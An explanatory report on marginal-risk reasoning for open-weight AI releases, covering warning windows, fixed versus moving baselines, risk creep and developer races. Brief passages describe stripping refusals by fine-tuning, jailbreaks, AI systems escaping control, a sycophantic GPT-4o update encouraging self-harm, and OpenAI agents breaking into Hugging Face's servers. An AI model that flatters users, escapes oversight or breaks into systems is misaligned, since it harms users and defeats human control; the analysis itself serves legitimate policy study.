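# Marginal-Risk Reasoning and the Warning Window Before Open-Weight Models Catch Up

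## What is the warning window, and what does "marginal risk" mean?

A large AI model, such as one behind a chatbot, consists mainly of billions of numbers called weights. The developer adjusts the weights during training, and their final values determine how the model responds to a request. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, so every developer has to decide who may have the weights.

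An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. A closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stays on computers its developer controls, and people use it through an app or a programming interface. The press often calls open-weight models "open source", but most developers who publish weights don't release the training data and code, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "open-weight" instead.

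### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, filter requests and answers, and ban customers. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic caught people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, and banned and reported the accounts. If those people had run a downloaded model on their own machines, no company would have seen what they were doing.

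A closed model can also be withdrawn. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Hosting sites can delete their own copies of a model but not the copies people have already downloaded, and Llama-3.1-405B, one of the strongest open-weight models of 2024, fits on a USB stick.

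Developers train refusals into a model's weights, and a little further training can remove them. An attacker collects some examples of harmful requests paired with helpful answers and briefly trains the model on them. The refusals fade, while most of the model's knowledge stays. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the attacker does not need to write the examples, because the original model will produce them if prompted in the right way. Filters outside the model are even easier to defeat, because the user can choose not to run them.

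Only one skilled person has to do this work, because everyone else can download the result. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes models modified to remove their refusals.

Attackers still need serious hardware to run and retrain the largest open-weight models. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, leaving less for an attacker to unlock. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites evidence that such filtering resists harmful retraining ten times better than defences added afterwards, though a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies. Closed models are vulnerable to "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards, but their developers can keep repairing the defences.

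The same openness lets researchers inspect the model, hospitals run it without sending patient data anywhere, and speakers of small languages adapt it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026, Hugging Face investigated with open-weight models because the safeguards on leading closed models misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack.

### The warning window

The most capable models have so far been closed, and open-weight models have matched their abilities some months later. The warning window is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its appearance in an open-weight one. During this window, people can see what is coming while the developer can still police use of the closed model.

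One example comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested models on 70 short hacking tasks, such as finding a software flaw or taking a program apart to see how it works. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model, in February 2026. In June, the Chinese company Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.2, which did about as well as Opus 4.6 at every level of difficulty, so the window for those skills lasted four months.

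The result was different on a harder test, a simulated company network where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. Still, it suggests that each capability has its own warning window, and that several can be open at once. Later that summer, AISI and its American counterpart tested Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but remained well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking.

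AISI describes the window as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can use them to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers have an equally capable, unmonitored tool. For biology, the preparations include screening orders at companies that make DNA, so that nobody can buy the sequence of a dangerous pathogen unnoticed. Governments can write rules on testing before release, but these must be in force before the weights are out because released copies can't be recalled. Four months may be enough to patch a known flaw, but it is very short for passing a law. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current efforts to build this resilience as uneven and largely untested.

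The window does not guarantee safety while it lasts, as the misuse of Claude shows. Theft could also end it early, since stolen weights carry the same dangers as published ones. The same survey reported no known confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

### Absolute and marginal risk

Absolute risk is the total risk from all sources. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The two can differ greatly. Suppose analysts could estimate the yearly chance of a particular catastrophic attack, and a company is about to publish a new open-weight model roughly as capable as those already available.

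| What attackers can use | Chance of the attack, per 10,000 years |
|---|---|
| Tools of 2023 only | 10 |
| Tools of 2023 and the open-weight models already published | 30 |
| Tools of 2023 and the new model alone | 30 |
| All of these together | 31 |

If the company publishes, the absolute risk is 31. The marginal risk depends on which baseline the company subtracts. The new model adds 20 to a fixed baseline, the tools of 2023, but only 1 to a moving baseline that includes the models already published. A company with a rule against releasing anything that adds more than 5 would have to hold the model back if it used the fixed baseline, but could publish it if it used the moving one.

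Both sums are correct. The 1 is the effect of this release if nothing else changes, which is what a company deciding whether to publish would want to know. The 20 measures how dangerous the capability is in a world that did not have it before. Even the 1 can matter, because if the attack would kill a million people, an extra chance of 1 in 10,000 means 100 more expected deaths a year. A percentage increase alone doesn't show how many deaths are involved. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

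In practice nobody has numbers like those in the table. Catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances, so absolute risk is very hard to estimate. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) gives this as a reason why comparison is easier. Researchers can set the same task for one group with a model and another with only the internet, then compare the results. But someone must still choose the baseline. The same paper lists human performance, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) calls fixed baselines "pre-AI" and moving ones "post-AI", and finds that developers are inconsistent about which they mean.

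### Safety frameworks and capability thresholds

The choice of baseline has practical consequences through developers' safety frameworks. These published policies set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model needs stronger protections. If tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices build and use a biological or chemical weapon, for instance, the developer must guard the weights more closely, restrict access and monitor use. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework has a "High" level, for models that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and a "Critical" level, for models that could open unprecedented ones. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with such frameworks in October 2025. The thresholds are less precise than those in aviation or nuclear power, where regulators use explicit numbers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety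 Frameworks* (2025) scored every developer below 25% on defining tolerable risk in terms that outsiders could verify.

These frameworks fit open-weight models badly, because monitoring and access controls work only while the developer runs the model. Tse and colleagues, writing for the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and for Z.AI itself, conclude that an open-weight model should count as crossing a threshold at a lower level of ability than a closed one. They also conclude that developers should test the most an attacker could get out of the weights through malicious fine-tuning, which is further training to remove refusals or raise harmful capability.

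### How marginal risk became the usual measure

The idea of marginal risk became established in the debate over open models largely through *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). They were responding to a dispute in which each side cited studies that the other considered irrelevant. Showing that a model can explain how to do something dangerous proves little without checking what the same person could have found through a web search. Kapoor and colleagues examined seven kinds of misuse, from disinformation to bioweapons, and found that most past studies had not clearly made this comparison. They proposed a six-step framework for making it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has since described heightened marginal risk as one characteristic of the risks that safety frameworks are best suited to address.

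The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), written by 96 experts with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD, reported a "high-level consensus" that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. In early studies it cited, people with a 2023 chatbot found information relevant to bioweapons at about the same rate as people with only the internet, so the added risk looked small. But it also reported that openly released image generators had led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented.

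As a condition of the consensus, the experts wrote that companies or regulators must settle on a stable level of tolerable risk before using marginal risk, so that they can compare the two. Otherwise they could end up in a "boiling frog" scenario, in which small increases in risk add up until someone releases an unacceptably dangerous technology.

The 2026 edition endorses marginal risk less strongly. Its chapter on open-weight models mentions no consensus, describes marginal risk as "one approach" that is complex to apply in practice, and repeats the warning that small increases can add up to large ones. This may only reflect drafting, and it isn't enough to conclude that experts have abandoned the idea. A smaller change in wording could matter more. The 2025 edition made the comparison with "closed models or existing technology", while the 2026 edition makes it with "existing models or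 other technologies", and existing models include open-weight ones.

An open-weight model's marginal risk depends on which model it is compared with. It adds whatever harm an equally capable closed model's monitoring and refusals would have prevented, which may be a great deal, but it may add almost nothing compared with another open-weight model of equal ability. The first open-weight model to reach a capability closes the warning window, and the developer of the second can argue that its release adds little risk because the first is already available.

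### The two claims against the argument

The second developer's case is at issue here. Tse and colleagues write that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates what is "already cheap and accessible elsewhere". Critics make two claims about what happens when developers rely on this reasoning.

One problem with marginal-risk reasoning is that it lets risk climb step by step. If each release is allowed to be slightly riskier than the last, the baseline rises every time, and nobody can lower it by recalling models that are already out. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines could let absolute risk grow undetected across the industry. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls comparison with earlier open-weight releases a "slippery slope". Better defences could still reduce the total risk, so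 a rising baseline of capability does not necessarily mean rising harm. Even a single developer with no rivals could cause this climb by comparing each model with its own previous one.

The other claim is that the argument lets the least careful developer decide for the rest. Once the most permissive developer has published a model, every other developer can cite it as a reason to relax, and Williams and colleagues worry that one defector could lead many companies to loosen their protections at the same time. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises the possibility that this could happen even without a release, if companies count the models they expect from competitors and each behaves recklessly partly because it assumes the others will. Evidence for this claim would have to show that, because someone else had gone first, a developer published a model it would otherwise have held back.

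## When is it true that matching an existing open model adds no risk?

Suppose an attacker wants help finding flaws in a bank's software. Hugging Face already hosts a capable open-weight model, along with a copy that someone has modified to remove its refusals. A second company then finishes a model that is equally good at this work. Publishing it would give the attacker a second tool for the same job. Withholding it would affect only the researchers, hospitals and small firms who would have used it for something harmless, because the attacker can use the first model.

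In its strongest form, the argument that matching an existing open model adds no risk is correct for some models and some harms. But it depends on several facts about the attackers and the two models that developers can't take for granted.

### How to measure what an open model adds

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a six-step method for analysts from threat modelling, the computer security practice of working out who might attack a system and how.

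1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. A lone hacker and a state agency work differently.
2. Find out how much of this harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Find out what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or laws against distributing images of child abuse.
4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add, given those defences.
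5. Work out how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve or become cheaper to run.

Marginal-risk reasoning compares a model with existing tools because the web may already offer the same help and existing defences may already stop the harm. A scam email written by a model has to get past the same filters as one written by a person.

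The comparison with closed models is meant to stop analysts from assuming that closed models are safe. A company can watch for people using its model to search for software flaws, but security professionals do this legitimately, and the company can't easily tell them from criminals. If a closed model would have helped the attacker anyway, publishing the weights adds less risk than it seems to.

In one of their two case studies, Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools such as fuzzers, which feed a program unusual inputs until it breaks, and defenders can use the same tools with better access to their own systems. This February 2024 judgment depends on defenders keeping better access to the best tools and on stronger models not shifting the advantage to attackers, so each large improvement in models is a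 reason to reassess it.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable. Photoshop had existed for decades, and by 2020 people had used a Telegram bot to make more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. But people could adapt open image generators to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the adapted version, often on a laptop or phone. Kapoor and colleagues add that people will go on misusing the models already in circulation even if future models have robust safeguards. A developer that matches an existing open model relies on this fact, because nothing it does to its own model will affect copies of the earlier one.

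The second developer, however, is using a moving baseline. Steps two and three describe the world without any open-weight models, so the method measures the risk that open models add as a group. Kapoor and colleagues allow for "other relevant reference points", so the second developer's comparison is legitimate, but their low estimate for one kind of harm doesn't apply to that comparison.

### What people lose when a developer holds back

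The method leaves out the downsides of not publishing, as Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge. Ben Brooks argues that side of the case in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He saw OpenAI and Meta both settling into publishing weaker models and keeping their best ones closed, with both citing uncertainty about risk as a reason. Some researchers want governments to enforce such a gap. Brooks thinks it would leave everyone renting essential technology from a few large firms.

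To show how much people use the freedom to adapt open models, Brooks reports that developers had shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models and 140,000 of Meta's Llama. He would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that nobody could reduce at lower cost. He also wants confident evidence of that risk, because other people can block many harms later. For example, banks can stop suspicious payments, and fertiliser sellers can control who buys bomb ingredients.

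Brooks concedes that open models are easier to misuse than equivalent closed ones, and that their developers may be unable to withdraw them. He would accept a law that requires outside testing before release, disclosure of the results to government institutes, and a written explanation of why the developer is publishing the model. In August 2025 he claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages, but that claim is harder to rely on now that more capable models have come out.

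His argument would also let a developer publish the first open model at a new level of ability, and that release closes the warning window. No comparable open model exists yet, so the developer can justify the release only by weighing its benefits against the new danger. A second release at that level may add almost no danger, in which case even modest benefits would justify it.

If the new model is a perfect substitute for the old one, honest users gain as little from it as attackers do, so any benefit has to come from a difference between the two models. Some differences help only honest users. A hospital might need a clear licence or a developer it trusts, while an attacker ignores licence terms. Other differences, such as running on a cheaper computer, help both clinics and criminals. A developer who claims large benefits for a matching model should therefore be able to name the differences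 that produce them and explain why they don't help attackers too.

### Three conditions for misuse

Williams and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in London, examined a related decision, in which a company lowers its own protections because a competitor's equally capable model has weaker ones. They listed three conditions that would have to hold for the total risk of misuse to stay the same:

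- Attackers know about the competitor's model.
- They can switch to it with little trouble.
- They gain nothing from using the two models together.

They rated the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely, and they don't claim that the list is complete.

The conditions matter for two decisions. A developer might publish an open-weight model because an equally capable one is already available, or remove a closed model's refusals, filters or monitoring for the same reason. The second decision is much harder to justify.

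Both decisions assume that the models are equally capable, which is hard to establish. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections before it had determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. A company that struggles to measure its own model will also struggle to measure a rival's, especially if it relies on scores the rival chose to publish. An open-weight model is easier to assess because anyone can download and test it, including after malicious fine-tuning.

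The match also has to hold for each skill the attacker needs. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks but only reached the level of an older Claude model on a long simulated attack. A new open-weight model that matches GLM-5.2 on short tasks might do better on the long attack, which would give an attacker a reason to use it.

The claim that matching an existing open model adds no risk assumes that attackers know about that model. This is a reasonable assumption about professional hackers, who can read public model rankings. It is weaker for a person acting alone with little technical knowledge, who may use whichever model they have heard of. If a famous company publishes a model that matches an obscure one, it could give the capability to people who would never have found the other. The assumption is weaker still when the new model is closed, because the person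 may already use that company's chatbot. If the chatbot stops refusing harmful requests, they can get help without knowing that a more dangerous model exists.

Attackers can usually switch easily from one open-weight model to another, since both need similar software and hardware. The exception is a new model that is equally capable but much smaller. If the old model needs a rack of specialised chips and the new one runs on a gaming computer, many more attackers can use the new one.

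Williams and colleagues point out that switching from a closed model to an open one takes more effort. The attacker has to find hardware, install the model and either remove its refusals or find a copy without them. Companies that rent out access to open-weight models make this easier, though they know which models they are running and could do some monitoring. Safeguards on a closed model therefore still stop people who are unable or unwilling to switch.

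**Is there nothing to gain from using both?** Two models with the same overall score will often have different strengths. An attacker might use one to plan and the other to write code, or compare their answers, which would help a novice who can't tell when a model is wrong. A closed model's safeguards limit what an attacker can gain by combining it with an open one. An attacker may already be able to give the closed model the innocent-looking parts of a job and the open model the rest. If the company removes the safeguards, the attacker can use the closed model for every part it does better.

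Dropping safeguards has another downside that the three conditions leave out. Anthropic could report the accounts it suspected of weapons work only because it was monitoring them. If a company stops monitoring, the authorities lose that information, even if every attacker could get the same help elsewhere. The company can at least restore its filters quickly if it turns out to be wrong, whereas a developer who publishes weights in the mistaken belief that they match an existing model can't take them back.

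For misuse, the argument that matching an existing open model adds no risk works best when the new open-weight model is no better than the existing one at any step of the harmful task, no cheaper to run and not much better known. Even then, a developer could usually show at most that the new model adds very little risk.

### Accidents and loss of control

An attacker seeks out help and may need only one good model, but accidents happen to ordinary people using whichever model they have. As examples of accidents, Williams and colleagues list a chatbot giving harmful health advice, assisting a suicide attempt or contributing to "AI psychosis", in which talking to a chatbot damages the user's mental health.

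Suppose an unsafe chatbot has 1 million users, and a rival with 100 million users removes the protections the first one lacks. The number of people exposed rises from 1 million to 101 million. The first chatbot posed no danger to the rival's users, so its existence doesn't justify exposing them. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

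When a new open-weight model matches an existing one, the number of accidents stays about the same if its users switch from an equally unsafe model, but rises if they switch from a safer product or had not used a chatbot before. Williams and colleagues think the same may apply to structural risks, the harms that arise as AI changes institutions and incentives, because each new deployment could add to them.

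The risk of losing control of an AI system grows with the number of systems, because each could cause a disaster by itself. If one model has a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, two such models have nearly a 2% chance between them, assuming they fail independently. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped systems might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control than any one of them.

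Critics of marginal-risk reasoning give a similar example from biology. A laboratory has such poor security that it has a 1% chance of starting a pandemic each month, and it learns that another laboratory is just as careless. This doesn't make its own conduct acceptable, and correct marginal reasoning leads to the same conclusion. The laboratory adds 0.99 percentage points to the monthly risk, almost as much as if the other one did not exist. It would be a mistake to treat two sources of accidents like two copies of the same tool. Williams and colleagues note that people sometimes consider the added risk low when one more laboratory starts work on a virus that others already handle, but those laboratories operate under strict regulation.

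These critics also suggested that, with three to ten leading AI developers, each one's marginal risk should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total, which is too large a share for any of them to ignore. One reply tested this idea with a hypothetical in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone and a 10% chance of making their system safe. The first to finish determines the outcome, because a safe system would prevent later dangerous ones.

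The chance that at least one of the three developers succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Success leads to disaster nine times in ten, so the total risk is 89.28%. The table repeats the calculation for one and two developers and compares the results with a case in which each developer independently has a 1% chance of causing a disaster.

| Number of developers | Total risk, reply's example | Added by the last developer (points) | Total risk, 1% each | Added by the last developer (points) |
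|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 | 1% | 1 |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 | 1.99% | 0.99 |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 | 2.97% | 0.98 |

The reply's arithmetic is right. The third developer adds 2.88 points, about a thirtieth of the total, because the disaster was already very likely without it. When each risk is small and independent, as on the right of the table, every developer adds nearly its full share. The original critic accepted the correction but added that developers use similar technology. If two systems would fail for the same hidden reason, the second adds less than the right-hand columns show.

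In a world of eight billion people, those 2.88 points still come to about 230 million expected deaths. The example also shows a limit to considering one developer at a time. If only one of the three stops, the risk falls by 2.88 points, but if all three stop, it falls to zero.

### "If I don't, someone else will"

Each of the three could truthfully say that stopping alone would achieve little. Philosophers examined this excuse long before anyone applied it to AI. Glover (2003), *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej*, the Polish translation of an essay first published in 1975, begins with a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if the country did no such research, but correctly says that somebody else would take the job. Glover observes that if we accept this argument, it is hard to find a wicked act it doesn't excuse,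 since someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer. Yet he thinks the argument is very hard to refute, particularly for people who judge acts by their consequences.

The usual reply is "what if everyone did that?" Glover finds it unhelpful because the answer depends on how one describes the act. It sounds terrible for everyone to publish a dangerous model but harmless for everyone to publish a model that adds nothing to what is already public, and a developer would naturally choose the second description.

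Glover has more hope for an answer based on side effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research might do something useful instead. The refusal might also make such research a little less respectable among colleagues, and it lets the scientist campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Glover pays special attention to what he calls spirals, in which the number of people doing something affects how many others do it, as when people sell a currency because others are selling. A model release could contribute to a spiral if other developers treated it as permission to publish their own, and the first developer would have to count that effect too.

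Glover admits that side effects aren't always decisive. An obscure scientist with a large family and no other job offers may have little influence and a lot to lose. A leading AI company is in nearly the opposite position, because its rivals study what it does.

Glover also warns against counting very small harms as zero. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village where a hundred people each have a plate of a hundred beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has clearly done harm. The next week, every bandit takes a single bean from each plate. No villager could notice the difference any one bandit makes, but all the lunches are gone, and Glover holds each bandit responsible for a hundredth of each villager's loss. The principle applies to harms that add up across users, such as bad health advice, but has less force where an attacker needs only one downloadable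 tool and a second changes nothing.

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) gives a clear reason to count only the difference an act makes. In his example, rising water has trapped a hundred miners, and the weight of four people on a platform would raise the lift that saves them. Four people are ready to help. A fifth could join them or go elsewhere and save ten other lives. Joining would leave those ten to die for no reason, even if it seemed to earn the fifth person a share of the credit for saving the hundred. A developer who withholds a model that matches an existing open one may similarly give up some good without preventing any harm.

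A later case in the same book supports the opposite conclusion. Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him. Neither changed the outcome, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm. On that view, two developers whose models both give attackers the same dangerous ability could each be at fault, even though each can say that the other's model would have provided it anyway.

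Parfit later changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that the effects of single acts are enough to explain such cases. If neither gunman knew about the other, each acted wrongly because he had every reason to think that his shot would kill. If they had agreed to shoot together, each did wrong by making the agreement, since it made the other more likely to fire. Parfit then considers groups whose members jointly cause a harm, such as pollution, where one person's restraint would make no difference. Each should still hold back if there is the slightest chance that enough others will, as long as doing so is no burden. If there is no such chance and holding back is a burden, one person's restraint makes the outcome slightly worse.

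On this later view, it matters a great deal whether the other model is already out. Once people have downloaded it, a second developer's restraint can't undo that, and the rescuer on the platform is a fair comparison. Two developers who each plan to publish, and who each use the other's plans as an excuse, are like gunmen who have not yet fired, because the harm would not happen if both held back. A company that cites a model it merely expects from a rival is in the same position and has a much weaker excuse.

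Courts have faced the same puzzle. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause the cancer mesothelioma. Each mine's operator could correctly argue that the worker would have become ill anyway from the other four exposures. Lawyers usually ask whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's conduct, and by that test no operator is liable. Some legal systems drop the test when several parties contributed to the harm, and their courts would hold every operator liable.

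Williams and colleagues did not attempt a full legal analysis, but they think AI companies could face similar claims, for instance if several models helped someone make sexual images of the same person without consent. They expect the case to be particularly strong against a company that recognised a danger, added safeguards and then weakened them because a competitor had done less. Such a company could hardly claim that it had not foreseen the harm, and it might have to pay damages even if it proved that its decision made no difference.

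## How can releases that each add little risk add up to a large one?

The courts in the asbestos example look back at harm that has already happened, so they can consider all five mines together. A developer deciding whether to publish a model compares only its own release with what attackers can already get. Even if every developer made that comparison honestly and correctly, total risk could still climb, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next release.

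### Fixed and moving baselines

Each published model is added to the moving baseline but not to the fixed one. In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen worry that, with a shift towards moving baselines, each model could look safe enough by itself while the combined risk became unacceptable. They recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk by the time it becomes too high. The last recommendation requires an estimate of total risk, which developers don't need to make if they measure only against existing models.

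The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, has also described this problem. Its *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* uses the term "risk creep" for cases where several models each add too little risk to cross a threshold, but the small additions compound into a large increase in risk.

### Twelve small steps

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the open frontier (the most capable open-weight models at a given date) stands at 100 on a scale of some dangerous capability, such as breaking into computer networks. Under a fixed rule, no developer may publish a model more than 10 points above that starting level. Under a moving rule, no developer may publish a model more than 3 points above the best existing open model. Developers publish one after another, and each goes as far as the moving rule allows.

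| Release | Level | Above the best earlier open model | Above the starting level | Fixed rule | Moving rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 | 3 | 3 | Passes | Passes |
| 2 | 106 | 3 | 6 | Passes | Passes |
| 3 | 109 | 3 | 9 | Passes | Passes |
| 4 | 112 | 3 | 12 | Refused | Passes |
| 8 | 124 | 3 | 24 | Refused | Passes |
| 12 | 136 | 3 | 36 | Refused | Passes |

The fixed rule blocks the fourth release, although its developer could still publish a weaker version at 110. The moving rule blocks nothing. Every step is 3 points, and the steps add up exactly:

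(103 − 100) + (106 − 103) + … + (136 − 133) = 136 − 100 = 36

All twelve developers have measured risk correctly and followed the moving rule, but the rule only requires them to check the risk each release adds, not the total.

The moving rule also sets no limit on speed. One developer publishing once a year would take twelve years to reach 136. If twelve developers took turns and each published once a year, they would reach it in one year, and each could truthfully say it had added only 3 points.

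The scale measures capability, and risk may not rise in proportion to it. Suppose a novice can complete a certain attack only with help from a model at 120 or above. The sixth release, at 118, doesn't make the attack possible, but the seventh, at 121, does. A developer who could measure risk directly would find a large marginal risk at the seventh step and could stop there. Small steps pass a marginal-risk check when risk rises smoothly, or when the tests are too coarse to show how much 3 points help an attacker. Coarse tests are a realistic assumption, since Anthropic had trouble telling whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the company's own threshold.

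Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that using existing models as the baseline could let risk grow exponentially. In the illustration, risk grows steadily because each step adds a fixed number of points. It would grow exponentially if the rule instead allowed a fixed percentage increase. If each release may be 10% riskier than the last, risk can double after about eight releases and be nearly eleven times higher after twenty-five.

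A fixed baseline works in the illustration because an attacker picks the best model available, so only the highest published level matters. Accidents, however, add up across models, and a developer that compares its own model with the world of 2023 sees only its own share of the risk. To limit the total, somebody has to assess the combined risk of all the models, whichever baseline each developer uses.

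### One large step

If the permitted step is zero, a developer may match the best existing open model but not exceed it, so the open frontier stays at 100 as long as everyone obeys.

Then one developer ignores the rule and publishes a model at 120. Every other developer may now publish at 120, and each of those releases counts as adding no risk. The limit for everyone is the highest level anyone has published, so one careless developer raises it even if the other nine are careful. If the rule still allowed steps of 3, the jump to 120 would save the others almost seven steps, and they could keep increasing from there.

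Williams and colleagues distinguish the slow accumulation of risk, which they call a "boiling frog", from the effect of a single defector, which they call a "race to the bottom". They were writing about weakened safeguards, but their reasoning also applies to companies that publish weights. They think either dynamic could occur if no regulator intervenes, and that companies would quickly follow a defector to avoid a competitive disadvantage. They expect a gradual rise in risk to provoke a slower public backlash, although it could still attract attention if it contributed to a visible incident.

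Allowing less added risk per release slows the rise in total risk, but no limit protects against a developer who ignores the rule, because that developer's releases still count toward the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns that irresponsible developers could shift the baseline for everyone.

The defector might honestly believe that its model's benefits outweigh the danger, or it might have underestimated what the model can do. A thief who posted a closed model's weights online would raise the baseline just as effectively.

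Risk may add up even without a defector. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung pointed out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that companies might include the models they expect from competitors in their baseline. If five developers had each finished a model at 120, and each was sure that another was about to publish, each would treat 120 as the baseline and publish. Each would believe it had added nothing, yet together they would have moved the open frontier by 20 points.

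Even a rule with a step of zero would let the level creep up, because developers can't measure a match exactly. Suppose each developer aims for exactly the current best level but, because of testing errors, its model turns out 2 points better half the time and 2 points worse the other half. The errors don't cancel out, because a weaker model leaves the baseline unchanged while a stronger one raises it by 2 points. After twelve releases, the open frontier will have risen by 12 points on average.

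A moving baseline can also make things safer. Williams and colleagues mention a European transport regulation principle called GAMAB, from a French phrase meaning "globally at least as good", which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Each safety improvement therefore raises the standard for the next system. But a developer who says its open-weight model merely matches what is already available is comparing it with the most dangerous model that people can download. That standard loosens whenever a careless developer releases a more dangerous model, and a careful developer's restraint does not tighten it.

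### Why the baseline does not come down

Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases one-directional because nobody can recall the copies. Even if the developer later regretted the release at 120, went bankrupt or lost a court case, the next developer could still point to that model.

The baseline risk from closed models can fall. If a closed developer switched off its filters and a regulator ordered it to turn them back on, competitors could no longer point to that developer to justify weak safeguards of their own. Tse and colleagues also note that the company hosting a closed model can fix it for every user at once, while a corrected open-weight model helps only where people choose to install it. Anyone who wants the dangerous version of an open-weight model will keep the copy they have.

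Each release can therefore loosen the standard for judging later ones, and no release tightens it again. Tse and colleagues list society's resilience as one of four things that determine how dangerous a release is, along with the model's capability, who might misuse it and where people use it. Total risk can therefore still fall if defences improve faster than the most capable open models.

It would be hard to tell whether small risks are adding up, because developers can't see what people do with downloaded models. If twelve models had together made online crime worse, investigators would struggle to say how much each had contributed, or whether AI was responsible at all. So a developer who argues that existing open models have caused little visible harm is relying on evidence that nobody is well placed to collect.

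### What happens to the warning window

Total risk can rise while the warning window stays the same length. Suppose closed models gain 2 points of capability a month and have reached 112 when the open frontier is at 100. Closed models passed 100 six months ago, so the window is six months. If open-weight developers take one step of 3 points every six weeks, they also gain 2 points a month, and the window is still six months when they reach 136. Governments that track only the length of the window would miss the rise in risk.

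A defector shortens the window. If somebody publishes an open-weight model at 120 six months later, when closed models are at 124, the release comes only two months after closed models passed 120. Defenders who had planned on six months to prepare for that capability get two. Measurements are needed to determine how long the real window is and whether it is shrinking.

Marginal-risk reasoning can also make the warning window much less valuable without shortening it, by undermining the policing and early notice that make it useful.

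Policing ends before open-weight models catch up if the closed developers drop their safeguards. Suppose a company stops monitoring its model at level 124 because another company's closed model at that level has no monitoring. The window for that level is still open, since no open-weight model has reached it. But an attacker can now use the capability through either company's product, and neither company is watching for accounts that seem to be used for weapons work.

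Early notice disappears if the capability thresholds never trigger. In the illustration, a threshold fixed at 120 would trigger at the seventh release, but a threshold of 10 points above the best existing open model would never trigger, because no release goes more than 3 points above the last. Meta's February 2025 framework contains a stricter version of this relative threshold. According to Williams and colleagues, a model meets the framework's "critical" threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". Read literally, this would let through two equally capable models that could each enable the catastrophe, because neither is essential to it. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice.

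### The case against a fixed baseline

These problems favor a fixed baseline, but the Frontier Model Forum gives three reasons for hesitating. A fixed standard could hold back a developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. Developers may be unable to keep to it without industry-wide or international standards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

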